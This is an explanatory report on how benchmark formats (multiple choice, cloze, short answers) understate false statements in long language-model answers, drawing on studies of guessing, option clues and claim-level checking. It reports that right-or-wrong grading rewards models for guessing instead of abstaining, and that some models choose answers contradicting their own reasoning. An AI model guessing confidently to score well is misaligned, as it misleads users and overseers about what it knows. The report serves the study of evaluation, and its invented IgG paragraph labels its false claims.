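# Measuring false statements in long answers from language models, and why multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank tests understate them

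## False statements in long answers, and the formats used to test for them

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answers a question by continuing its text. People mostly read answers that are whole paragraphs, which can contain dozens of separate statements, and any one of them can be false while the rest are true. The tests that developers use to compare models grade shorter answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares many of these tests to standardized school exams that give a point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A model can do well on such exams and still make false statements in long answers, so researchers have looked for ways to count those statements directly.

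### How a model writes an answer

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model takes in the question and the answer so far and calculates the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The process stops when the model produces an end-of-answer marker or reaches a length limit.

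No step in this loop checks whether a sentence is true. The model learned its probabilities by training to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text, so they reflect how such text tends to continue. This often produces true statements, because a fact that thousands of writers have stated in much the same way is also a probable continuation. But *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) points out that a false continuation can be more probable than the correct one, particularly where the correct fact is rare in the training text or writers have expressed it inconsistently.

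Connecting a model to a search engine changes the text it continues from, but not the loop that generates the answer. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check biographies written by PerplexityAI, an assistant with web search, against Wikipedia, which supported 71.5% of the statements. That was an early system, but two years later Kalai and colleagues reported that the latest models still produced plausible falsehoods, and they applied their analysis to search-assisted models too.

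It is tempting to blame the word-by-word procedure itself. Kalai and colleagues advise against this, since a human speaker also produces one word at a time. In their account errors arise because training fits the model to the distribution of language, and they would arise even if every sentence in the training text were true. The proof goes by way of a simpler task. Mix valid statements half and half with random errors, and use the model to sort the mixture, counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. If err_sort is the share of the mixture that ends up on the wrong side, and err is the share of errors in the text the model generates, then

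$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{sort}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of possible errors, and δ a measure of miscalibration that they argue is small after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A model that missorts a tenth of the mixture will therefore produce errors about a fifth of the time or more, less the two corrections. Birthdays are the plainest case. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, which makes |V|/|E| tiny, and there is no pattern from which to work a date out. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at the end of pretraining. Later training can bring errors down.

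Writing in sequence creates its own source of error in long answers. During training, the model predicts each token from the flawless context of a finished text, but in use it continues from its own output. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes how this mismatch, usually called exposure bias, can cause one wrong token early on to lead to further errors.

### Misinformation, disinformation and unfaithfulness

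For these measurements, misinformation means false statements that a model produces without anyone intending to deceive. *CARE-MI* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a set of Chinese test questions on maternity and infant care, also makes the absence of malicious intent part of its definition, but uses the word a little more widely to include misleading, nonsensical and poor-quality output. Intent separates misinformation from disinformation. You can't tell them apart from the text alone, because the same false story about a vaccine is disinformation if someone gets a chatbot to invent it and then posts it, but misinformation if a chatbot gives it in reply to a parent's honest question.

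This report is about false statements about the world, whether or not the user supplied a document. Unfaithfulness to a supplied document is a separate fault. Early research on text generation dealt largely with unfaithfulness. Researchers gave a program a table of records or an article to summarise, then checked whether its output stuck to the source. A summary can be unfaithful because it adds a true fact that the article lacks, or it can faithfully repeat the article's mistake.

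"Hallucination" is the more common word, and it often covers both falsehood and unfaithfulness. Xiang and colleagues mention it in a footnote but use "misinformation" instead. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods, but note that these have little in common with human hallucination, which involves perception.

### Five ways to put one question

A question on China's National Medical Licensing Examination asks for the only class of antibody, or immunoglobulin, that can pass through the placenta into the fetus. The answer is IgG, one of the five classes in humans. A tester can put this question to a model in several formats.

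In a true/false test, the model is given a statement, such as "IgM crosses the placenta", and has to agree or disagree, so random guessing is right half the time.

In a multiple-choice test, the format the exam uses, the model picks one of several listed answers (here IgM, IgG, IgA and IgE), and the tester compares its choice with a key. A random guess has a one in four chance of being correct.

A cloze test leaves one gap in a sentence, such as "The antibody class that crosses the placenta is ___", and the model fills it, usually with a single word. The model has no options to choose from, but the rest of the sentence narrows down what could fit.

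A short open question has one brief correct answer and comes without options. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to give it only if known, and got three different wrong dates. The model could have abstained by declining to answer or replying "I don't know". Ordinary right-or-wrong marking gives an abstention the same zero as a wrong date, so a guess can only help the score.

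A long-form answer is at least several sentences long, and the model selects its content. There is no agreed minimum length. The answers that Xiang and colleagues collected averaged between four and five sentences. The ChatGPT biographies in the study by Min and colleagues averaged about eight sentences, and the checkers drew about 35 separate facts from each biography.

### The complaint of 2023

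Xiang and colleagues complained that researchers had tested models for misinformation only with relatively simple formats, such as multiple-choice and cloze tests. They wrote that such tests usually either require a single token from the model or rely on simple scores. These scores include accuracy, which is the share of correct picks, and perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a given text (lower means more expected). They also include ROUGE and BLEU, which count the words that an answer shares with a reference text. None of the four requires anyone to check which statements in a paragraph are true.

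The word "only" is too strong, because the table of earlier datasets in *CARE-MI* marks several as suited to long answers, including TruthfulQA, with 817 questions, and ELI5, with about 272,000. Min and colleagues had also published their statement-by-statement check of biographies earlier the same year. The abstract of *CARE-MI* makes the more defensible claim that "few" earlier works had looked at misinformation in long answers. By 2025 that claim was partly out of date. Several broad benchmarks for hallucination existed, but Kalai and colleagues quote that year's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, as saying that such benchmarks had "struggled to gain traction", and they found that the most influential tests still marked answers simply right or wrong.

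### Two meanings of "understate"

Simple tests can understate misinformation if a model scores better on the same question when it sees the options. A model that would have written "IgA" unprompted may choose the correct answer, IgG, once it is listed, or may pick it by luck. Xiang and colleagues' results point this way, since all seven models they tested did better on true/false questions than on open-ended ones. On a correctness scale from 0 to 1, most reached about 0.8 on the true/false questions, while only the two GPT models reached 0.6 on the open-ended ones. The models date from 2023, and the comparison is loose because the true/false set included questions built from medical databases, which had no open-ended version and on which the models generally did better. The gap therefore mixes the effect of the format with the difficulty of the questions. A clean test would ask the same questions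 in both formats.

A simple test can also understate errors because it checks only one part of what a model might write. Recording that the model chose option B doesn't show what it would have written in the fourth sentence of a long answer. Min and colleagues found that, in biographies from three systems, Wikipedia supported a markedly smaller share of the statements in the later parts of the text. They suggest two reasons. The first is that writers tend to begin with well-known facts, such as nationality and profession, which also appear most often in training text. The second is that early errors lead to later ones. They concluded that short answers alone "may not provide an adequate assessment" of factual precision. The three systems and their figures are long out of date, but a test that ends after one word will miss later errors in any model that makes them.

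Removing the answer options corrects the inflated score, but it leaves the later sentences of a long answer unchecked, because a short open question also tests only the first fact.

### One correct choice and an eight-claim answer

Suppose a model picks IgG from the exam's four options. Asked the same question in a chat window, it replies with this invented but typical-looking paragraph:

> IgG is the only antibody class that crosses the placenta. It is also the largest antibody molecule. The neonatal Fc receptor carries it across. Transfer starts by the second trimester, and most of it happens in the third. At term, the baby's IgG level is about equal to the mother's or higher. The mother's IgG then protects the baby for about five years. After birth, IgA arrives in breast milk.

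The paragraph contains eight claims. A claim is one statement that a checker can verify on its own. The checker may be a person or a judge model, which is a language model that grades answers or checks claims. Both need evidence to check against, and most of the evidence for these eight claims is in StatPearls (2026), an online medical reference; two reviews of maternal antibodies, *IgG Placental Transfer in Healthy and Pathological Pregnancies* (Palmeira, Quinello and colleagues, 2011) and *A Double-Edged Sword* (Mpakosi, Moutsopoulou and colleagues, 2026); and *Principles of Vaccination* (Wodi and Morelli, 2021), a chapter of the vaccine handbook of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

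| Claim | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| IgG is the only class that crosses | Supported | Mpakosi and colleagues and StatPearls agree |
| IgG is the largest antibody molecule | False | StatPearls: IgG weighs 146 kilodaltons, IgM 970 |
| The neonatal Fc receptor carries it | Supported | Palmeira and colleagues cite experiments on perfused placentas |
| Transfer starts by the second trimester | Supported | Palmeira and colleagues: from week 13 |
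| Most transfer happens in the third | Supported | Palmeira and colleagues: fetal level 5–10% of the mother's at weeks 17–22, 50% at weeks 28–32 |
| The baby's level at term at least about equals the mother's | Supported | Palmeira and colleagues: usually 20–30% above it |
| Protection lasts about five years | False | Wodi and Morelli: the first few months after birth |
| IgA arrives in breast milk | Supported | Mpakosi and colleagues: about 90% of the antibodies in human milk |

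Both false claims are far from the truth. IgG is the lightest of the five classes by the StatPearls weights, and *Human plasma protein N-glycosylation* describes IgM as the largest antibody in human plasma "by far". If the claim had said "the largest class" instead of using the word "molecule", a lenient checker could have let it pass, because IgG is the most plentiful class in the blood. *Immune Mechanisms Underlying Neonatal Protection Following Maternal RSV Vaccination* (Nikolaou, Giapros and colleagues, 2026) puts the half-life of the mother's IgG in the infant at three to four weeks. Even at four weeks, it would halve about 65 times in five years. In *Long-term measles antibody profiles following different vaccine schedules in China*, infants' measles antibodies fell below the protective level after 2.4 months on average. The five-year claim is also the more dangerous of the two errors,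 since a parent who believed it might see no hurry to vaccinate.

Some of the six true claims are true only on a generous reading. Palmeira and colleagues write that IgG is the only class that "significantly" crosses the placenta. *Biologics During Pregnancy and Breastfeeding Among Women With Rheumatic Diseases* adds low levels of IgA, and *Deciphering the Role of Maternal Microchimerism in Offspring Autoimmunity* mentions a recent suggestion that IgE may cross as well. A checker using a standard reference work would accept the claim about which antibodies cross the placenta, but one using the review of biologics might not. Careful studies therefore describe a claim as supported by the evidence consulted, rather than as true. The claim about the baby's IgG level at term holds only for the usual case. Palmeira and colleagues report that when the mother's IgG is very high, the baby's tends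 to stay below it.

This model scores 1 out of 1 on the multiple-choice test. In its long answer, 6 of the 8 claims are supported, so its factual precision (the share of its claims that are supported) is 75%. The claim-level error rate, the share of all checked claims that are false or unsupported, is 25%. The answer-level error rate is the share of answers with at least one such claim, and it would be 100% for a hundred answers like this one.

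All of these figures cover only what the paragraph contains. Palmeira and colleagues report that babies born before 33 weeks have substantially lower IgG levels than full-term babies. The paragraph leaves this out, although the parent of a premature baby would want to know it. To detect the omission, a tester has to measure factual recall, the share of the facts an answer should contain that it does contain. This requires a list of those facts made beforehand.

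## Multiple-choice tests: how they are scored and what they miss

To mark the IgG question, the tester compares the model's choice with the one answer in the key. A language model only produces probabilities for tokens, so the tester first has to turn these into a choice. The two main ways to do this can give the same model very different scores.

### The letter the model writes, or the option it finds most probable

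One way to score a multiple-choice test is to show the model the question with its lettered options and grade the letter it writes. Some testers instead compare the probabilities that the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. Many chatbots reason in words before they choose, so software has to find the final letter in a longer reply. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 questions about the day's news to six chatbots with web search. Their software looked for the letter between tags. If it couldn't read a reply, it retried up to three times and then marked the answer wrong.

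A model sometimes chooses a letter that contradicts its own explanation. When asked which department houses India's foreign intelligence service, GPT-5 chose A, the Ministry of External Affairs, then explained that the correct answer was the Cabinet Secretariat, option D. Such contradictions made up 137 of the 1,497 errors that Suzgun and colleagues classified, and occurred in about one in every hundred answers.

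In the second method, the model doesn't see a list of options. The tester takes the text of each option in turn and calculates how probable the model finds it as a continuation of the question. For an option of n tokens, this is the product

$$P(\text{option}\mid\text{question}) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(t_j \mid \text{question},\, t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})$$

where t_j is the option's j-th token. Every factor is below 1, so long options tend to lose. An option of two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each scores 0.25, while one of six tokens with 0.7 each scores only 0.12, even though the model found each of its words more predictable. Testers often correct for this by taking the n-th root, which gives 0.5 and 0.7 and reverses the choice. Picking the option with the lowest perplexity amounts to the same correction.

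Wei, Chen and Luo (2024), in *Rethinking Generative Large Language Model Evaluation for Semantic Comprehension*, scored 24 models on 11 benchmarks with several versions of both methods. LLaMA-2 70B averaged 75.2% when they compared the letters and 60.4% when they compared the options' text with a correction for length. MPT-7B, a small model not trained to follow instructions, rose from 36.0% to 54.3%. The gap between the two models therefore shrank from 39 points to 6 when the scoring method changed. Both models are from 2023, but a published multiple-choice score still means little unless the tester reports how they determined the model's choice.

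### What guessing adds

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest. With m options, a random pick is right one time in m, so the expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

A model that can answer 75% of the questions without guessing will score about 81% on average with four options if it guesses the rest at random (0.75 + 0.25/4). If it can always rule out two wrong options before guessing, it will average 87.5%.

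A tester can run the formula backwards to estimate k from a score:

$$k = \frac{ms-1}{m-1}$$

This recovers the 75% from the score of 81%, but it assumes blind guessing. For the model that can rule out two options, it gives 83%, because the score does not distinguish knowing an answer from half-knowing it.

Models don't guess at random either. In *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) put the correct answer last on every question and swapped the first two options, which were both wrong. When GPT-3.5-turbo answered a question on maternity and infant care wrongly, it chose the first option 41% of the time before the swap and 83% of the time after it. The swap also changed its accuracy on a set of school science questions by 15 points, although the correct answer stayed in the same place. GPT-4's accuracy changed by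 about 3 points at most. A habit of picking the first option adds no more to a score than blind guessing does if the tester spreads the correct answers evenly over the positions, as Suzgun and colleagues did by rotating them.

A stricter remedy is to ask each question once for every rotation of its options and give credit only if the model is right every time. Random guessing then has a 1 in 256 chance of earning credit on a four-option question. Wei and colleagues found that this rule lowered LLaMA-2 70B's score from 75.2% to 58.4% and MPT-7B's from 36.0% to 2.2%. Scores drop partly because fewer lucky guesses earn credit and partly because models switch away from a correct answer when its position changes, so the stricter score may be lower than what a model would get right in its own words.

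### The same questions with and without options

Asking the same questions with and without the options directly measures how much the options help. Li and colleagues did this with 100 questions from CARE-MI, the Chinese maternity and infant care benchmark, and had people mark the written answers as right or wrong. GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and ChatGLM-6B all scored higher when given the options. Li and colleagues then correlated each model's results in the two formats, question by question. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model got the same questions right both times. The correlations were 0.39 for GPT-4, 0.70 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.33 for ChatGLM-6B, which Li and colleagues called remarkably low.

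That overstates the case a little. A correlation of 0.70 isn't low, and the correlation can't reach 1 when a model scores higher in one format than in the other. If a model gets 80% right with options and 60% without, and every question it gets right without options is also one it gets right with them, the correlation is only 0.61. The figures are also imprecise because the test had only 100 questions, and the 0.39 for GPT-4 is compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 0.55. The result does show that a correct choice was a poor guide to whether these 2023 models could answer the same question in words.

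Wei and colleagues ran a larger comparison on one model of the same generation, LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. They used MMLU, a collection of exam questions in dozens of subjects, and removed questions that make no sense without answer options, such as "Which of the following...". On the remaining 7,223 questions, the model scored 54.0% with options and 39.7% without.

The best evidence for recent systems comes from Suzgun and colleagues. They asked the same six chatbots one day's news questions, from April 6, 2026, with and without the five answer options, which gave 850 pairs of answers. Three judge models marked the free answers against the key. They accepted paraphrases and close rounding, but marked replies such as "I could not find this" as wrong. All three agreed on 805 of the 850. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without, depending on the judge, an average drop of 16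 to 17 points. It fell by 11 to 13 points for the strongest systems and by 22 for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. In Arabic, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 32 points. Suzgun and colleagues planned to have a person check a sample of the judges' marks, but this had not yet been done.

The guessing formula makes it possible to see how much of these gaps blind guessing could explain. Treating the score without options as k gives a prediction for the score with them:

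| Test | Score without options | Predicted score with blind guessing | Actual score with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat-13B on exam questions, four options | 39.7% | 54.8% | 54.0% |
| Six chatbots on news questions, five options | 70.2–71.1% | 76–77% | 86.9% |

Blind guessing is enough to account for the older model's whole gap. This check is rough, because GPT-4 marked each free answer by deciding which of the four options it most resembled, so a rambling answer could earn credit by luck. For the 2026 chatbots, blind guessing explains only about 6 of the 16 or 17 points. On the questions they couldn't answer unaided, they must have picked the correct option about 55% of the time, compared with 20% for blind guessing.

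When Suzgun and colleagues turned off web search in another experiment, the chatbots still chose the correct option on 51% to 61% of the questions about events in the US and Canada that happened after their training ended. Background knowledge of a story often seems to be enough to rule out the less likely options. The options also show how precise an answer has to be, so part of the gap may come from free answers that were right but too vague for the judges.

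Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compared models' accuracy with and without answer options on two difficult exam-style tests, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. They kept only questions that two people agreed were specific enough to answer without options and had a single correct answer. On the 126 such questions in GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by over 20% across models when they removed the options, and the best model scored 60%.

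All four experiments test the effect of removing options, but none tests the effect of answer length. Li and colleagues call their free format "long-form generation", but they told the models, "Just answer in one sentence". Some of the free answers Suzgun and colleagues collected, notably from Claude and Gemini 3 Flash, included longer explanations, but the judges compared only the central fact with the key. Suzgun and colleagues expect ordinary questions to produce "hallucinated details within otherwise correct responses", which their marking wasn't designed to count.

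### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose replacing multiple choice with a method they call answer matching. The tester gives a model the question without answer choices and lets it answer freely. A second model then receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply means the same as the reference. This is easier than deciding whether a reply is correct without seeing the right answer, which testers often ask a judge model to do.

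The comparison used MATH, a set of competition math problems whose answers software can verify exactly. Each method's agreement with the verified result was measured by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Method | Agreement with verified result (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, a small Qwen3 model | 0.97 |
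| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, no reference answer | 0.72 |
| Each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option, options not shown | 0.07 |

When ordinary multiple choice disagreed with the verified result, 85% of the disagreements were cases in which the model chose the correct option but gave a wrong answer when it had to write one. Judging each option separately put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often marked different questions as correct, so similar averages don't show that two methods agree on individual questions. On the two exam-style tests, where people did the reference marking, recent models used as matchers agreed with a human marker about as well as a second human did.

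Answer matching works only when a question has one correct answer that a tester can write down beforehand. It also checks only that answer, so a reply that names IgG but gets the duration of protection wrong would still match.

### What the options give away

A model may be able to answer a multiple-choice question without seeing the question itself. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, so guessing gives 10%. MMLU-Pro's creators used a language model to write many of the extra wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that such options are easier to tell apart from the correct ones. The experiment doesn't establish that ordinary models answer this way, because they haven't had this special training and may well use the question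 when they have it. Without the training, the same Qwen3 model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

In ordinary use, answer options can help a model by letting it choose the one closest to its own figure. Suzgun and colleagues reproduce GPT-5's reply to a question about the rate of gun licences in British Columbia. GPT-5 found 357,053 licences and a population of 5,130,251, calculated a rate of about 6.05 licences per 100 people, and chose "about 6,240 per 100,000" as the closest option. This was correct, so the reply got full marks. But the two numbers give 6.96 per 100, almost exactly halfway between the correct option and a wrong one, 7.7%. Checking each claim in the reply would have revealed the false figure.

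A model that chooses the right option may also accept the wrong ones as true. For *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) collected questions that a model answered correctly in every possible order of the options, which would normally count as solid knowledge. They then turned each option into a separate statement and asked the model whether it was correct. On questions from MMLU, GPT-4o accepted 95.1% of the true statements but rejected only 73.0% of the false ones. LLaMA 3 70B accepted 97.2% of the true statements and rejected 41.7% of the false ones. A model like this could pick IgG from the list every time and still agree that IgA crosses the placenta.

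Wang and colleagues conclude that models may be choosing the least incorrect option without treating it as the only correct one. A tendency to say yes would produce much the same pattern, since it would raise the acceptance of both true and false statements. However, they also replaced the correct option with "None of the above", a test in which a tendency to say yes doesn't help. On questions that both models had previously answered correctly in every ordering of the options, GPT-4o chose "None of the above" about 60% of the time and LLaMA 3 70B less than 25% of the time. This result is harder to explain by a tendency to say yes, though models may also avoid "None of the above" because it is so rarely the right answer.

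They also took questions that the models had got wrong and replaced the chosen option with meaningless text. The models then switched to the correct answer between 31% and 58% of the time. Guessing among the three remaining real options would give 33%, so the lower figures may reflect only chance. The higher ones suggest that a question's difficulty depends partly on how tempting its wrong options are, which has little to do with whether a user would get a true answer.

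Multiple-choice questions also nearly always have true premises, so the tests don't measure whether a model notices a false one. Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in each of 100 questions, for instance by crediting a real statistic to the wrong organisation, and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". Four chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% on normal questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on these, where guessing would give about 17%. The questions were deliberately misleading and only in English, and Suzgun and colleagues treat the results as suggestive. But people do misremember the news, and a worried parent may well ask a question with a false premise, such as why a baby needs no vaccines for five years.

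### Recognising a true statement and writing one

Theory gives a reason to expect models to make more errors when they write statements than when they judge whether statements are valid. An inequality from Kalai and colleagues relates the share of errors in generated text to the rate of mistakes in sorting an equal mix of valid statements and errors. Its short proof helps explain what the bound does and doesn't imply about multiple-choice tests.

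The threshold for counting a statement as valid is a probability of 1/|E|. The model can make two kinds of sorting mistake:

1. It puts some errors above the threshold. If these are a share a of all possible errors, there are a·|E| of them, each with a probability above 1/|E|. Together they make up at least a share a of what the model writes.
2. It puts some valid statements at or below the threshold. If these make up a share b of the training text, a model whose probabilities match that text will produce low-probability statements at about the same rate, at least b − δ. There are at most |V| valid statements among them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid statements can account for no more than |V|/|E| of this output. The rest must be errors.

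Adding the two gives

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; a + b - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

and because each kind of statement fills half the mixture, a + b is twice err_sort. At the extreme, a model that sorted no better than a coin toss would write almost nothing but errors.

The argument assumes that the training text contains no mistakes, which favors the model, and that all errors in the mixture are equally likely. In practice, the most important assumption is that δ is small. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, which is possible because its output would no longer resemble the training text. Later training can move a chatbot partly in that direction, which weakens the bound.

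This inequality needs the error rate for sorting, which means judging each statement on its own, and a multiple-choice score doesn't measure that. Multiple choice only requires the model to prefer the correct option to three or four others, which are usually written to be tempting. In Wang and colleagues' results, GPT-4o got every one of the selected MMLU questions right as multiple choice, in every order. Given equal numbers of true and false statements made from the same questions, it would have misjudged about 16% of them, and LLaMA 3 70B about 31%. Wang and colleagues' yes-or-no questions don't exactly match Kalai and colleagues' probability threshold either, but they are closer to it than multiple choice is. A model with a perfect multiple-choice score can therefore still make many sorting errors, and by the inequality, those errors imply false statements in what it writes.

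### Why all-or-nothing marks reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues also argue that right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Even a random guess on a four-option question earns an average of a quarter of a point. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that always answer, and these models will also include uncertain details when they write a paragraph.

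Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question's instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with zero still given for "I don't know". The expected score from answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. With t at 0.25, a wrong answer costs a third of a point, just enough to cancel the gain from blind guessing among four options. It wouldn't deter a model that had ruled out two of them, since its guess has an even chance of being right. The threshold has to be much higher than chance if the aim is to reward a model for knowing what it doesn't know.

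### The case for keeping multiple choice

Frederick J. Kelly introduced multiple-choice questions in 1916 as a faster and more objective alternative to marking essays, and they dominate the testing of language models for the same reasons. Once software has found the chosen letter in a reply, nobody has to interpret it, so two laboratories with the same replies will get the same score. Suzgun and colleagues chose the format because they needed to mark thousands of answers in six languages. They estimated that disagreement between judges made their free-answer scores uncertain by 2 to 3 points.

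Cost is a weaker argument for multiple choice than it used to be. Chandak and colleagues tested 17 models and found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with a large model as the matcher. Models wrote longer replies when they saw options, because they often worked out an answer first and then went through the list when that answer wasn't on it. This extra text cost more than the matching did. But a model could fool a matcher by giving a vague reply or several answers at once. Chandak and colleagues didn't test this, and suggest publishing multiple-choice scores alongside the matching scores for now, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only on answer matching. Converting old tests to answer matching also removed more than half of their questions, because the wording depended on the options.

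Inflated scores may not matter to someone who only wants to know which model is better, provided all models gain about equally. The evidence is mixed. Suzgun and colleagues found that their six chatbots ranked the same with and without answer options, whichever judge marked the answers. Chandak and colleagues tested 17 models and found that several changed places. Some open-weight models fell, while chat-oriented ones such as GPT-4o mini rose. Changes in order are less likely to show up among six systems than among 17, so I would not rely on a multiple-choice ranking to separate models with similar scores.

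TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, is the best-known test whose multiple-choice format was revised to fix a flaw. It began as a test of written answers. In the original multiple-choice version, each question had one correct answer and several wrong ones, some of which paraphrased each other, so a model could do well by choosing the odd one out. In 2025, the test's makers released a version with one correct and one wrong answer per question, matched for length and form where possible. Models scored about the same on both versions, and the makers concluded that earlier results were probably sound.

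The guessing formula makes this less reassuring. Blind guessing scores 50% on average with two options but only 20% with five, so a model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest should score 80% on the new two-option version and 68% on the old five-option one. Similar scores on both suggest that models were already getting some help from the longer lists, perhaps by avoiding paraphrases or because several of the wrong answers were easy to dismiss. The new version still contains clues too, since Chandak and colleagues' specially trained model scored 83% on it without seeing the questions.

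Multiple choice can also make a model look worse than it is. When Wei and colleagues asked LLaMA-2-Chat-13B to divide 1,224 by 9, it wrote the correct answer, 136, without answer options but chose 135 when given a list of them. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) looked for such cases in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the correct option from a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes a question. If the probe is right and the model is wrong, they take this as a sign that the model encodes the answer without using it. On TruthfulQA, the probe scored 21 points higher than the model's own choices for Qwen2.5 7B and 20 points higher for Llama 3.1 8B.

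But the probe was trained on questions with marked answers, as was Chandak and colleagues' options-only model. If a test's correct options have a recognisable style, the probe may have learned that style rather than the facts. The gap was also large on questions about age stereotypes, where the right answer is often that the text doesn't give enough information, but the models tended to choose a definite answer. The gap mostly disappeared on tests of knowledge. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the probe did no better than either model's own choices.

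## Cloze tests, perplexity, ROUGE and BLEU

Answer options give a model clues. A cloze test removes them and asks for one missing word. Perplexity and the overlap scores ROUGE and BLEU can cover the whole of a long answer, but one false number in a paragraph hardly changes any of the three.

### How LAMA turns a fact into a gap

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, built LAMA, one of the earliest and most widely used cloze tests for language models. It starts from facts stored as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). For each relation the researchers wrote one template by hand, here "[S] was born in [O]". Software puts the subject in its place and leaves a gap for the object, which gives "Dante was born in ___". The model then calculates a probability for every word in a fixed vocabulary of about 21,000, and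 its answer is the most probable one:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in V} P(y \mid x, t_r)$$

where x is the subject, t_r the template for relation r, and V the vocabulary. The model gets a point if this word is the stored object.

Most of the facts came from Wikidata, a public database, and covered 41 relations. The best model, BERT-large, filled 32.3% of these gaps correctly. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%. BERT did much better on relations where each subject has one object and each object one subject, such as capital cities (74.5%), than on those where both can have several (24.3%). BERT is a 2018 model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, and it doesn't write answers.

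Petroni and colleagues used only single-token objects, because producing several tokens involves extra settings that would have affected the scores. The model's answer has to match the stored object exactly. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", the stored object is "dog", but BERT's first choice was "dogs". It also preferred "Labour" to "Labor" as the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes. Neither answer earns a point, so a cloze score can make a model look less accurate than it is.

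### Why the wording changes the result

A template is only one of many ways to express a relation. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) looked for better templates. They searched Wikipedia for sentences containing the subject and object of a known fact and turned the words around them into templates. They also paraphrased templates by translating them into German and back. Changing "plays in" to "plays at" in the template for a footballer's position raised BERT's accuracy on that relation by 23 points. For religion, "x who converted to y" scored 60 points higher than "x is affiliated with the y religion".

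Across all 41 relations, the smaller BERT-base model scored 31.1% with the original templates, 34.1% with the best single template for each relation, and 39.6% with a weighted combination of several. Counting a fact as known if any template produced it raised the score to 52.6%. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues later collected 328 paraphrases of templates for 38 relations. Every model they tested often gave different answers to different wordings of the same fact, though consistency was much worse for some relations than for others.

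Petroni and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues argue that a LAMA score is a lower bound on what a model knows. This is right about facts that the model would have produced under another wording, but a model can also fill a gap correctly without knowing the fact. For example, more than half of the answers for native language are "French", so a model that always wrote "French" would get more than half of them right. Other researchers found that the spelling of a name was sometimes enough to guess the answer.

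Small additions to the sentence expose some of these guesses. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes two altered versions of LAMA. One inserts a negation into each sentence, and the other puts a misleading word in front, such as "Talk?" before a statement about what birds can do. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this research, reports that negations and irrelevant statements sharply reduced BERT's accuracy. It also reports that further training made models much more robust, so the size of the drop doesn't show how current systems would perform.

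The lower bound on what a model knows does not measure how much misinformation its users read. A parent who asks a chatbot about antibodies uses one wording and reads one reply. If that reply is false, it doesn't help the parent that another template would have produced the right word.

### One right word

Suppose a tester uses the sentence "Maternal IgG protects the baby for about ___ months". The model might fill in "six" or "nine", but it can hardly make the five-year mistake in the running example, because the sentence already gives the unit. A cloze test supplies most of the statement, and the model can't get the supplied part wrong.

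The test also stops at the gap, so it doesn't check what the model would write after a correct "six". The tester could add a cloze sentence for each later fact, but would have to guess which facts the model would bring up, and each sentence would again begin with correct text instead of the model's own.

### Perplexity

Perplexity covers every token in a text. For a text of N tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

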